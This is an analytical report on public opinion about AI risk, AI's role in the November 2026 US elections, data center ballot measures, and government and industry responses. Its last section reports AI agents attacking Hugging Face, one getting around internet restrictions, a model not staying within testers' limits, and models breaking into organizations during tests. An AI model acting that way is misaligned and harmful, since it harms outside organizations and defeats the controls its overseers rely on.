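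The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, one of the researchers was the speaker, and the study had no control group. About 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced. If none of them had changed their views, the average increase would fall from 6.4 points to 4.4.

Only one of these studies asked about stopping development. In April 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, recruited 300 Americans online in groups of 50. Each group read or watched one item from the news media, such as a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and answered the same questions before and after. On average, support for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems rose from 24% to 39%. If the laboratories did not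 pause quickly, 22% favored a government moratorium before and 35% after.

Those gains are the largest in any of the studies, although the Fox News item lowered support. They come from one of the weakest designs. Participants who have just read an article urging a pause can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. With 50 people in a group, the margin of error on a share near half is 14 points, so the 54% for CNN and CNBC is weak evidence of which outlet persuades best. A critic of the study noted that Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, draws a liberal and educated crowd, and that 74% of its users had voted for Joe Biden over Trump.

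Asking people whether they changed their minds yields even higher numbers. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after an average of three minutes with educational material, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal rules. Some may have said so out of politeness, because they were being asked whether the material had worked.

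Three differences could help explain why warnings raised concern in these studies while national polls found almost no movement. The studies all asked for opinions right after the warning, and an effect that fades in a week won't show up in a poll. News readers also hear from people who disagree with the warnings. And by 2026 most Americans had heard the idea that AI might destroy humanity, so people new to it, whose opinions changed most in the Harvard study, were probably rarer than in 2023.

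### The warning that nobody has tested

Every study above concerns extinction or catastrophic risk in general. A warning about recursive self-improvement adds the claim that governments and the public would have no time to react. This might persuade more people because it explains why waiting is dangerous, or fewer because they would have to follow an argument about research productivity.

The nearest thing to a test is an informal survey by AI Impacts, a research group that had collected ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that an argument about speed was among the three that most increased people's estimate of the danger. The group classes this argument with those about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, so this result doesn't test the claim that machines will improve themselves. The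 differences between arguments were also small, with participants rating all of them, including a control argument, between 2 and 3 on average for how compelling they were.

A proper experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign members of a probability sample to read a fair summary of the intelligence-explosion paper, a report on the Hugging Face intrusion, an article about AI and jobs, or something unrelated. They could then ask whether participants support a slowdown that has a stated downside, and ask again a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between two groups, they would need about 1,550 people in each, or about 6,200 across all four groups, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

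### Divided experts and interested companies

Warnings might persuade few people because experts disagree or because the companies issuing the warnings stand to gain. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Jucan (2026), in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, notes that Yann LeCun took no part in the intelligence-explosion paper, although journalists often call him, Hinton and Bengio the three godfathers of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the arguments about AI safety were also the least concerned. That may mean that the skeptics have not read the arguments, or that people who already worry are the ones who seek them out, and a member of the public has no good way to tell which.

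In the AI Impacts survey, the argument from expert opinion did worse than any other at raising people's estimates of the danger. A comment on AI Impacts' write-up also noted that adding counterarguments reversed the effect, leaving people who saw both sides less worried than before. The survey was small and informal, but this finding is plausible and may help explain why real warnings, which usually meet counterarguments, do less than experimental ones.

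The suspicion of self-promotion arises because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public. Americans are inclined to be suspicious. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

Distrust does not necessarily weaken the case for a slowdown, though. Someone who thinks Amodei is exaggerating to attract investors may discount what he says about superintelligence and still want the government to control him. At least 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement even though the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it.

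When the people giving a warning have a stake in it and experts disagree, the public probably doubts predictions more than reports of what has already happened. In the ABC News poll, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. Such hacking had been in the news all summer, so nobody needed an expert to predict it.

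## Did AI change votes in the US elections of November 2026?

AI probably moved few votes from one party to the other on November 3, 2026, even though more than half of voters called it a factor in their choice. Democrats won both chambers of Congress amid anger over prices and President Trump, and that swing makes any smaller effect of AI hard to detect. Local votes on data centers are easier to interpret, because opponents of development won 40 of 41.

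### What voters told the Voter Poll

The argument that AI mattered relies mostly on the Voter Poll, a survey that the research firm SSRS ran for the Associated Press (AP) and several television networks. In CNN's breakdown, 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them "a major factor". Voters who answered "crucial" backed Democratic House candidates by about 66% to 31%.

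Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports NBC's total for the two answers as 56%, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) puts it at over half. This agreement doesn't make the result more certain, because all three networks publish results from the same survey.

The libertarian Cato Institute puts the combined share at 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. Companies are building many data centers in Ohio and Texas, yet voters there were hardly more likely than voters in the rest of the country to call AI a factor. If local fights over data centers had driven the answers, the share should have been noticeably higher in those two states.

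The sample is large but not entirely random. AP describes a plan to interview about 75,000 voters online or by phone before the election and another 25,000 at polling places in 15 states. The survey firm Verasight (2026) says it contributed 52,414 interviews. It recruits some of its panel through internet advertising. SSRS adjusts for this, but the true share answering "crucial" could still differ from 23% by more than AP's reported margin of error of 0.6 points.

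### Why one poll finds 23% and another 1%

Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked voters after the election what had driven their vote, and AI came last at 1%. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the figure at a Newsweek event described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Two October polls in the table also suggest that AI drove few votes. The NBC figure comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), which nonetheless argues that the issue was important.

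| Poll | What voters had to do | Result for AI and data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Voter Poll, in CNN | Rate each issue separately | 23% crucial, 33% major factor |
| NBC News, October, in Reason | Name the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, October, in Cato Institute | Name the most important issue for their vote | Under 1% |
| Cygnal, after the election, in Mills | Say what drove their vote | 1%, the lowest of the options |

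As in the preelection polls, AI scores higher when voters can choose several issues. If every voter considered corruption, grocery prices and AI crucial, but grocery prices the most pressing, AI would score 100% when voters rated each issue and 0% when they named only one.

Voters also rated AI low compared with other issues on the same scale. More than half called government corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living, according to *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026). Both shares are about twice the share for AI. When voters in the same survey had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, CBS News (2026) reported on election night.

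If the polls are comparable, only one in 23 to one in eight of the voters who called AI crucial would have ranked it first. But the single-issue question probably underestimates AI's influence. A voter who sees no difference between the candidates on prices may choose based on her second issue. Another may answer "cost of living" while thinking of an electricity bill that he blames on data centers, as *Reason* points out.

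The Voter Poll asked about AI and data centers in a single item, so its results don't separate voters worried about data centers affecting their well water from voters worried about superintelligence.

The estimate of how many votes AI moved depends heavily on the share of voters who found it decisive. In the earlier calculation, nearly 3% of voters switched when 23% found AI decisive, but only about an eighth of 1% switch if 1% do. Even that small a shift could have decided the Senate race in Mississippi, where dozens of votes separated the candidates the morning after the election, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). But almost any issue could have decided a race that close.

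### The Democratic wave

Voters who called AI crucial favored Democrats 66–31, which looks like strong evidence that the issue helped the party. ABC News' figures for men and women imply that Democrats won the House vote by about 54% to 44%. Other voters must therefore have favored Democrats by only about 3 points, compared with 35 among those who called AI crucial. If AI had caused that entire difference, it would account for about 7 points of the Democrats' 10-point lead.

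A simpler explanation is that Democrats cared more about AI, as they did about most issues that year, which could have produced the split without AI changing any votes. Before the election, 54% of Democratic candidates' supporters and 34% of Republicans' told Pew that AI was very important to their vote. In an electorate that voted 54–44 Democratic, those shares would make AI-minded voters 66% Democratic, the same as in the Voter Poll.

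Other grievances can account for most of the Democratic vote. Boak and colleagues report that about two-thirds of voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and that about eight in ten of those voters backed the Democrat. These Democratic voters were about 53% of the electorate, nearly the whole Democratic vote. AI could still have made some of them more determined or brought them to the polls, but few of them needed it as a reason to vote against Republicans.

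Republicans who disliked data centers mostly stayed with their party. CBS News found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, while ABC News reported that 93% of Republicans voted for a Republican House candidate and 6% for a Democrat. That 6% made up about 2% of all voters. Even if AI had persuaded all of them, which is very unlikely, Democrats would have kept most of their lead without those votes. Independents matter more, since they made up a third of voters and favored Democrats by 56% to 39%, but CBS News (2026) attributes the result mainly to the economy and Trump.

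Democrats also gained across the country, not just in places with fights over data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, reports a net Democratic gain of 262 state legislative seats as of November 5. Democrats added members in 54 chambers and Republicans in none.

Polling errors don't suggest a late surge of anger about data centers either. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that preelection polls understated the Democratic margin by an average of about 4 points in 27 races for governor and the Senate. They understated it by nearly 9 points in the Texas and Georgia Senate races but by only 2 in the Ohio Senate race, where the Democratic candidate emphasized data centers more than almost anyone.

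The best evidence that AI helped Democrats comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo. Among people who opposed data centers in their communities, 48% intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The association remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, so Democrats' dislike of data centers doesn't fully explain it.

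Data centers may still not have changed votes. Two independents who give the same answers on party and ideology can differ in how angry they are at Trump, who had praised data centers, and the angrier one may both oppose data centers and vote Democratic. Some people may also have picked a candidate first and then adopted that candidate's view of data centers, as Lenz found with Social Security.

Comparing similar places would be more convincing. Researchers could match precincts near a proposed data center with similar precincts far from one, then compare how much the Democratic share rose in each between 2022 and 2026. If it rose by 12 points near the sites and 11 points elsewhere, the local fight added about one point. The national wave would cancel out because it affected both groups. But this method would miss voters who worry about AI wherever they live.

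### Candidates who ran against data centers

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won an Ohio Senate seat after making data centers a central theme of his campaign and calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" (*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026)). Gina Hinojosa also made data centers central to her winning campaign for governor of Texas. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms.

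Brown's Senate races in Ohio in 2024 and 2026 allow a rough check. He lost the first by just under four points and won the second by about five, a gain of eight or nine points, while the national House vote moved about 12 points toward the Democrats. The comparison gives no sign that opposing data centers won him extra votes, but it can't rule that out, because in 2026 he faced a different opponent and was no longer the incumbent.

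Reason cites an analysis Dave Vorland posted on X, in which Democrats whose ads led with data centers tended to do worse than other Democrats. Campaigns may have used the message most in races they were already struggling to win, which would produce this pattern even if the ads worked. Reason suggests another explanation, that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the candidates differed little on the issue.

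Some Republicans had certainly become more skeptical of data centers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the Newsweek event that Texas governor Greg Abbott had done so as the election approached, as had Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor. Abbott lost, and Shapiro won by about 22 points. Mamo hadn't seen their internal polling, but if they shifted because they feared losing votes, that was electoral pressure, which can change what politicians promise without changing who wins.

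Far fewer candidates campaigned on AI itself. Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after making his record of promoting state AI regulation central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But Democrats won almost everywhere that year.

### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its large donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs'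 biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

| Spender | Race | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Democratic primary, New York's 12th District, against Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| Public First | The same primary, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
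| Public First | Democratic House primary, for Valerie Foushee | Over $1.6 million | Foushee won |
| Leading the Future | House primary in Florida, for Jared Moskowitz | Over $300,000 | Moskowitz won the seat |
| Building the Future | South Carolina Senate, for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |

The New York primary was the networks' biggest fight. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of frontier AI, and Leading the Future set out to defeat him. It succeeded even though Public First spent nearly twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not have to choose between caution and speed. The attack may have had more effect on legislators elsewhere, who now know that backing a law like Bores's could bring a similar campaign against them.

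Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, where winning doesn't show that the money changed votes. After the campaign, it had just over $20 million left of the roughly $100 million it launched with in August 2025. Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans backed by either network lost their close races. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

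The industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive seat. Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, supported Republican senator Darline Graham in the final weeks. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, told Miller and colleagues the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you."

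That is possible, but Graham had other problems. Trump had chosen her to fill the seat after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died in July, and about six in ten voters in the race said she lacked the experience for the job, as Boak and colleagues report. The money also arrived because the seat already looked in danger, and a donor who funds the weakest candidates will usually see them lose, whatever voters think of the donor.

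Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly every statewide race there, according to Miller and colleagues. The losses are poor evidence about AI, because his fortune comes from several industries and he has many political aims. They do show that very large sums did not protect Republicans from the swing, and the AI networks spent much less.

### Votes on data centers

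On local ballots, people could vote on data centers without having to choose a party. Bonatesta counts 27 measures against data centers that passed and 13 in their favor that failed. The industry's only success came in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments, including data centers.

The Cato Institute objects that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that they varied in strength. It describes those 21 as restrictions that passed, but Bonatesta lists 15 restrictions that passed and six measures favoring development that failed. The objection is still fair, and the list strengthens it. Nine of the 40 victories, including all seven in Illinois, were advisory votes with no legal force. Of the 31 with legal effect, 20 were in Ohio and 11 elsewhere.

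The legal effects also differ widely. Voters approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones, in five states. Three measures in Maine stop building for only six months, and two in Adams County, Ohio, just set up zoning rules. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a citywide vote before any large development. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says in its full headline that all ten states voted to ban data centers, but five did not.

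Ohio had so many measures partly because residents were organized. A coalition of lawyers and volunteers helped more than a dozen communities draft theirs, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Measures reach the ballot in places with many opponents, and often where a company has proposed a site, so the 40 victories do not show how a randomly chosen town would vote.

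By WVXU's figures, the median vote against data centers in Ohio's 21 contests was 77%, and the closest contest was 53% against. National polls had found that 65% to 75% of people opposed a local center. Unlike support for background checks on gun sales, opposition to data centers was about as strong in votes as in polls.

Voters in two Ohio cities also removed officials who had supported data centers. Piqua recalled three commissioners, each with at least 70% voting for removal, and Urbana recalled its mayor with 73%. These are the clearest cases of politicians losing their jobs over AI infrastructure. The national swing explains far less here than in a race for Congress, because a recall has no opposing candidate and the complaint was the officials' support for data centers. Other local grievances may have added to the margins.

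### Buildings more than laboratories

None of the 41 measures limits how a company trains, tests or releases an AI model. Most target electricity demand, land or the approval process. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that many apply only to data centers above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, so they keep out the huge ones that AI companies want but not ordinary ones.

Even the effect on building is limited. More than 200 projects are planned or under way in Ohio, and WVXU expects most of those with permits or already under construction to go ahead. State law often protects approvals that a developer already holds. National Law Review adds that sites with approval and power may become more valuable as new ones become harder to build, so restrictions that local residents wanted could benefit companies that secured their sites early.

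Companies can also build elsewhere. The Cato Institute mentions a $15 billion expansion by Google in Malaysia, though there is no evidence that local votes caused it. Enough bans could eventually slow frontier AI by making computing power scarcer, but 31 binding votes in towns and counties are far too few to do that.

The reasons people give fit this reading. In the August survey, 65% of adults opposed data centers in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. When asked why, 28% cited environmental harm such as water use, 15% cited noise and other effects on quality of life, and 10% cited utility costs. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, which is about one adult in twelve if that share refers only to opponents.

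Distrust of AI may play a larger part than those answers suggest, because people may prefer to cite water and noise, which are respectable objections that a planning board can act on. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose a local data center, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the Newsweek event that anxiety about AI shaped how people saw data centers. In Cygnal's focus groups, participants called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. But surveillance is a different worry from recursive self-improvement, and neither the surveys nor the focus groups recorded many people who wanted to stop a data center to slow research.

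Polls taken after the election suggest that voters would welcome action against the AI industry but did not vote on that basis. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, an advocacy group, published that poll, and the advantage does not show how many people voted on the issue.

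The Voter Poll is less favorable to Democrats on AI as a whole. Boak and colleagues report that roughly two in ten voters thought neither party was better equipped to handle the economy or healthcare, and a larger share said the same about AI. Many of those voters backed Democrats anyway.

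## What have governments done in response to public concern?

Governments have done little of what majorities asked for. By early December 2026, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had passed no law meant to slow frontier AI. Several American states had set safety rules, but these do not require companies to slow down. A month after the election, President Trump signed the main federal law to come out of the argument over AI, and it will probably speed up data center construction.

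| What majorities asked for | Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop until safe (77%, Quinnipiac) | White House accord with six companies | Signed; voluntary | None required |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (68%, Data for Progress) | Sanders–Casar bill | Not law | Would slow it sharply |
| More regulation (about seven in ten) | FRONTIER Act | Not law | Mostly safety rules; one emergency power could halt a model |
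| More regulation | New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 | Law | Safety rules; little or no delay |
| More regulation | Senate's 99–1 vote to let states keep regulating | Moratorium removed | None directly |
| An off switch (86%, AIPI) | AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate | Safety rule; little or no delay |
| No data center nearby (65%, August survey) | Permitting law with rules on data center costs | Law | Probably speeds it up |
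| Effective rules even if they slow AI (55–73%, seven EU countries) | Delay of the EU's high-risk rules | Law | None on frontier AI; postpones safety rules |
| More regulation (69%, UK) | No frontier AI bill | – | None |

A measure that matches public opinion may still have other causes. Public opinion is a more convincing explanation when legislators respond to a complaint that voters actually made, or when they act against the wishes of their own party or donors.

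### The 99–1 vote

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from that year's budget bill. The vote protected the states' power to regulate AI, but it did not set any safety rules or slow any company.

The Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI rules can be explained at least as well by state officials' own interests as by public opinion. Republican governors and state attorneys general, who stood to lose power, had lobbied against the moratorium, and public support for state rules probably made it easier for senators to side with them. The wide margin is weak evidence of public influence, because the House had already passed the budget bill with the moratorium in it and the Senate became nearly unanimous only after a compromise on the clause collapsed.

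Despite the vote, Republicans were circulating similar language again by November 2025, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

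### Bills to pause, audit or switch off AI

The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to what supporters of a halt want. In the Data for Progress poll, 25% opposed it, and Common Dreams reports that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported it. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Sanders still wants to ban superintelligence and plans several AI bills for 2027, according to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026).

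How much the ban would do depends on its wording. Common Dreams describes a ban on creating superintelligence, while the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a ban on releasing it. A company can use a model for its own research without releasing it, so a ban on release alone would not restrict recursive self-improvement, and only the bill's pause would. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and to break into secured systems. Depending on how many criteria a system must meet, a regulator might argue that some 2026 models already qualify.

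Safety rules have more support in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and by mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to undergo independent audits, conduct safety assessments and report incidents. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model, including its use inside the company, on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". But the secretary serves the president, and the current president opposes slowing AI.

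*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting this bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. She may have to proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Representative Ro Khanna plans to go further with a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails exist. Voters seldom mention self-improvement when pollsters ask what worries them, so these provisions are probably more a response to the experts' warnings and the summer's incidents than to public demand.

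The off switch is a better test of whether Congress does what the public wants, since 86% of voters in AIPI's survey favored one. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September the Senate blocked a bill by Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, that would have required AI developers to build one. A similar House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, had sponsors from both parties but had not become law either. Bill Gates has argued that today's systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that mandatory monitoring would be more useful, which gives legislators a respectable reason to vote against requiring an off switch.

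### The data center law

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines, power plants and other projects, and makes large data centers pay more of their electricity costs. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in September. The Senate voted 73–25 to advance it on November 9 and passed it 62–33 on November 19. The House approved it 249–176 on December 1, and Trump signed it on December 3.

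The cost rules respond to a complaint voters made throughout the campaign. They apply to data centers that need more than 20 megawatts, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years. That is roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy, or about $3.5 billion a year across the whole industry.

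The rest of the law works against people who want fewer data centers. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls power the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure, and the law makes power projects easier to build. It also shortens the time for environmental challenges and limits who can sue, so some communities may lose ways to stop projects (AP, *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*). The White House expects the law to enable more data centers.

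Voters had several complaints about data centers, so legislators could address electricity bills separately from opposition to the buildings themselves. Someone worried about her electricity bill may be satisfied when a data center's owner has to pay, but the new cost rules do nothing for someone who opposes the building itself. According to Lidovky.cz's *Přijde záplava datacenter*, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, where her fellow Democrats had just won a Senate race partly by criticizing data centers, voted for the bill and said it would cut household energy bills.

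Opposition in the Senate grew from 25 noes on the first vote to 33 on final passage. No Dirty Data Center Deal's *BAAJA Vote Tracker*, a page run by campaigners against the bill, lists procedural votes of 70–27 and 65–31 in between. Some senators may have been reacting to changes in the text rather than to the campaign. In the House, most Democrats voted against the bill, and Blum reports that any version of it was considered less likely to pass under the new Democratic majority. Supporters therefore had good reason to pass it before January, while legislators who had just lost their seats could still vote.

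### Trump and the voluntary accord

Trump has refused to slow AI, arguing mainly that the United States is in a race with China. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," he told technology executives in September, in a recording that McQue quotes. Most Americans also want to stay ahead of China, so his position has some public support, but about two-thirds disapproved of his handling of AI that month.

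On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to measures such as internal and external safety audits. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that the accord leaves room for later legislation but creates no regulator. It does not limit the speed of development, and companies face no legal penalty for breaking their promises.

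The accord came five weeks before an election, when many voters were worried about AI, so Trump may have wanted to show that he was doing something. But Franzen cites a Semafor report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that became the accord. Public concern may still have contributed indirectly, because companies that expect regulation have a reason to offer a milder substitute.

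### What the new majorities can pass

By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans must join them there. If Trump vetoes the bill, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With every member voting, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans if none of their own members defect.

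Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be ‘Mr Veto’* reports that Trump said he would become "Mr Veto", but also that he and the Democrats would probably end up making deals. The data center law, which helped an industry he favors, gives some idea of the deals he likes. A pause would have to get past both the Senate minority and Trump, who has rejected it outright. Audits and incident reports have better prospects. Senator Ted Cruz, who helped lead the 2025 attempt to block state laws, told AP he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

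Democrats must also agree among themselves. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Senate leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer's office promises comprehensive legislation, but he hasn't taken a position on a special committee, and some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Schumer also tried to pass AI legislation in 2023, when he held nine closed forums, but none of the main bills became law. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) blames the secrecy, arguing that without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the need to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Both explanations could be true, though Republicans would have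 had the votes to block a bill even after open hearings.

Export controls may pass first. In November, House leaders of both parties backed using the annual defense bill to limit sales of advanced chips to China. Voters like export controls, but the immediate cause of the leaders' support was a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The limits would slow Chinese developers and leave American ones free to continue.

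### The states

State legislators have gone further than Congress. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties from January 2027. The legislature's original version also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature's leaders agreed to drop that clause, which could have delayed releases. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final law. Companies rarely support laws that would slow them down, so these endorsements suggest that neither law will delay them much.

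Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025. The original version called for the state to license private bodies to certify AI models, and for certified developers to receive protection in some lawsuits over harm. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent oversight of AI, lobbied for the bill. Certification was voluntary, so the bill did not limit the speed of AI development either, and the legal protection might even have made rapid release less risky for companies.

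Public demand for regulation was strong in many states, but the results depended on who held office and who objected. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law even though the technology trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

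In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed rules much like California's. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop Republican voters from nominating him, though the result doesn't show that AI was why he won. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

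### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU postponed AI rules it had already adopted, even though majorities of 55% to 73% of its citizens had told pollsters they wanted effective rules. Its AI law sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. The delay doesn't directly speed up frontier development, because separate rules cover general-purpose models.

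Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. An Opinium poll that month found that 69% of adults favored more regulation, so the government was in effect ignoring both its own promise and a large majority, and apparently expected few consequences.

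### Did public opinion cause the companies' pauses?

The only slowdowns in frontier development in 2026 were voluntary, and the companies gave safety and security as their reasons. OpenAI halted some training of its newest models for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause after an agent got around internet restrictions, and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within testers' limits in internal tests. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into three organizations during misconfigured tests. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model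 over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

The timing supports these explanations. Companies paused in the summer of 2026, within weeks of specific failures. Public opinion on the pace of AI has hardly changed since 2023, so it can't explain why they paused then and not earlier. In February 2026, when 63% of Americans were telling Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

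Companies don't usually admit to acting out of fear of the public, so their stated reasons for pausing are incomplete evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both had investors to reassure, and a company that carried on after hacking outsiders would have risked lawsuits and harsher laws. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, which may have influenced its second pause but came too late to influence the first. Public hostility probably made it riskier to ignore an incident, even though it did not trigger any of the pauses. A company that pauses for such reasons also decides when to start again, and OpenAI resumed its largest training run ten days after announcing that it was on hold.

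## When did public fear restrain nuclear weapons programs?

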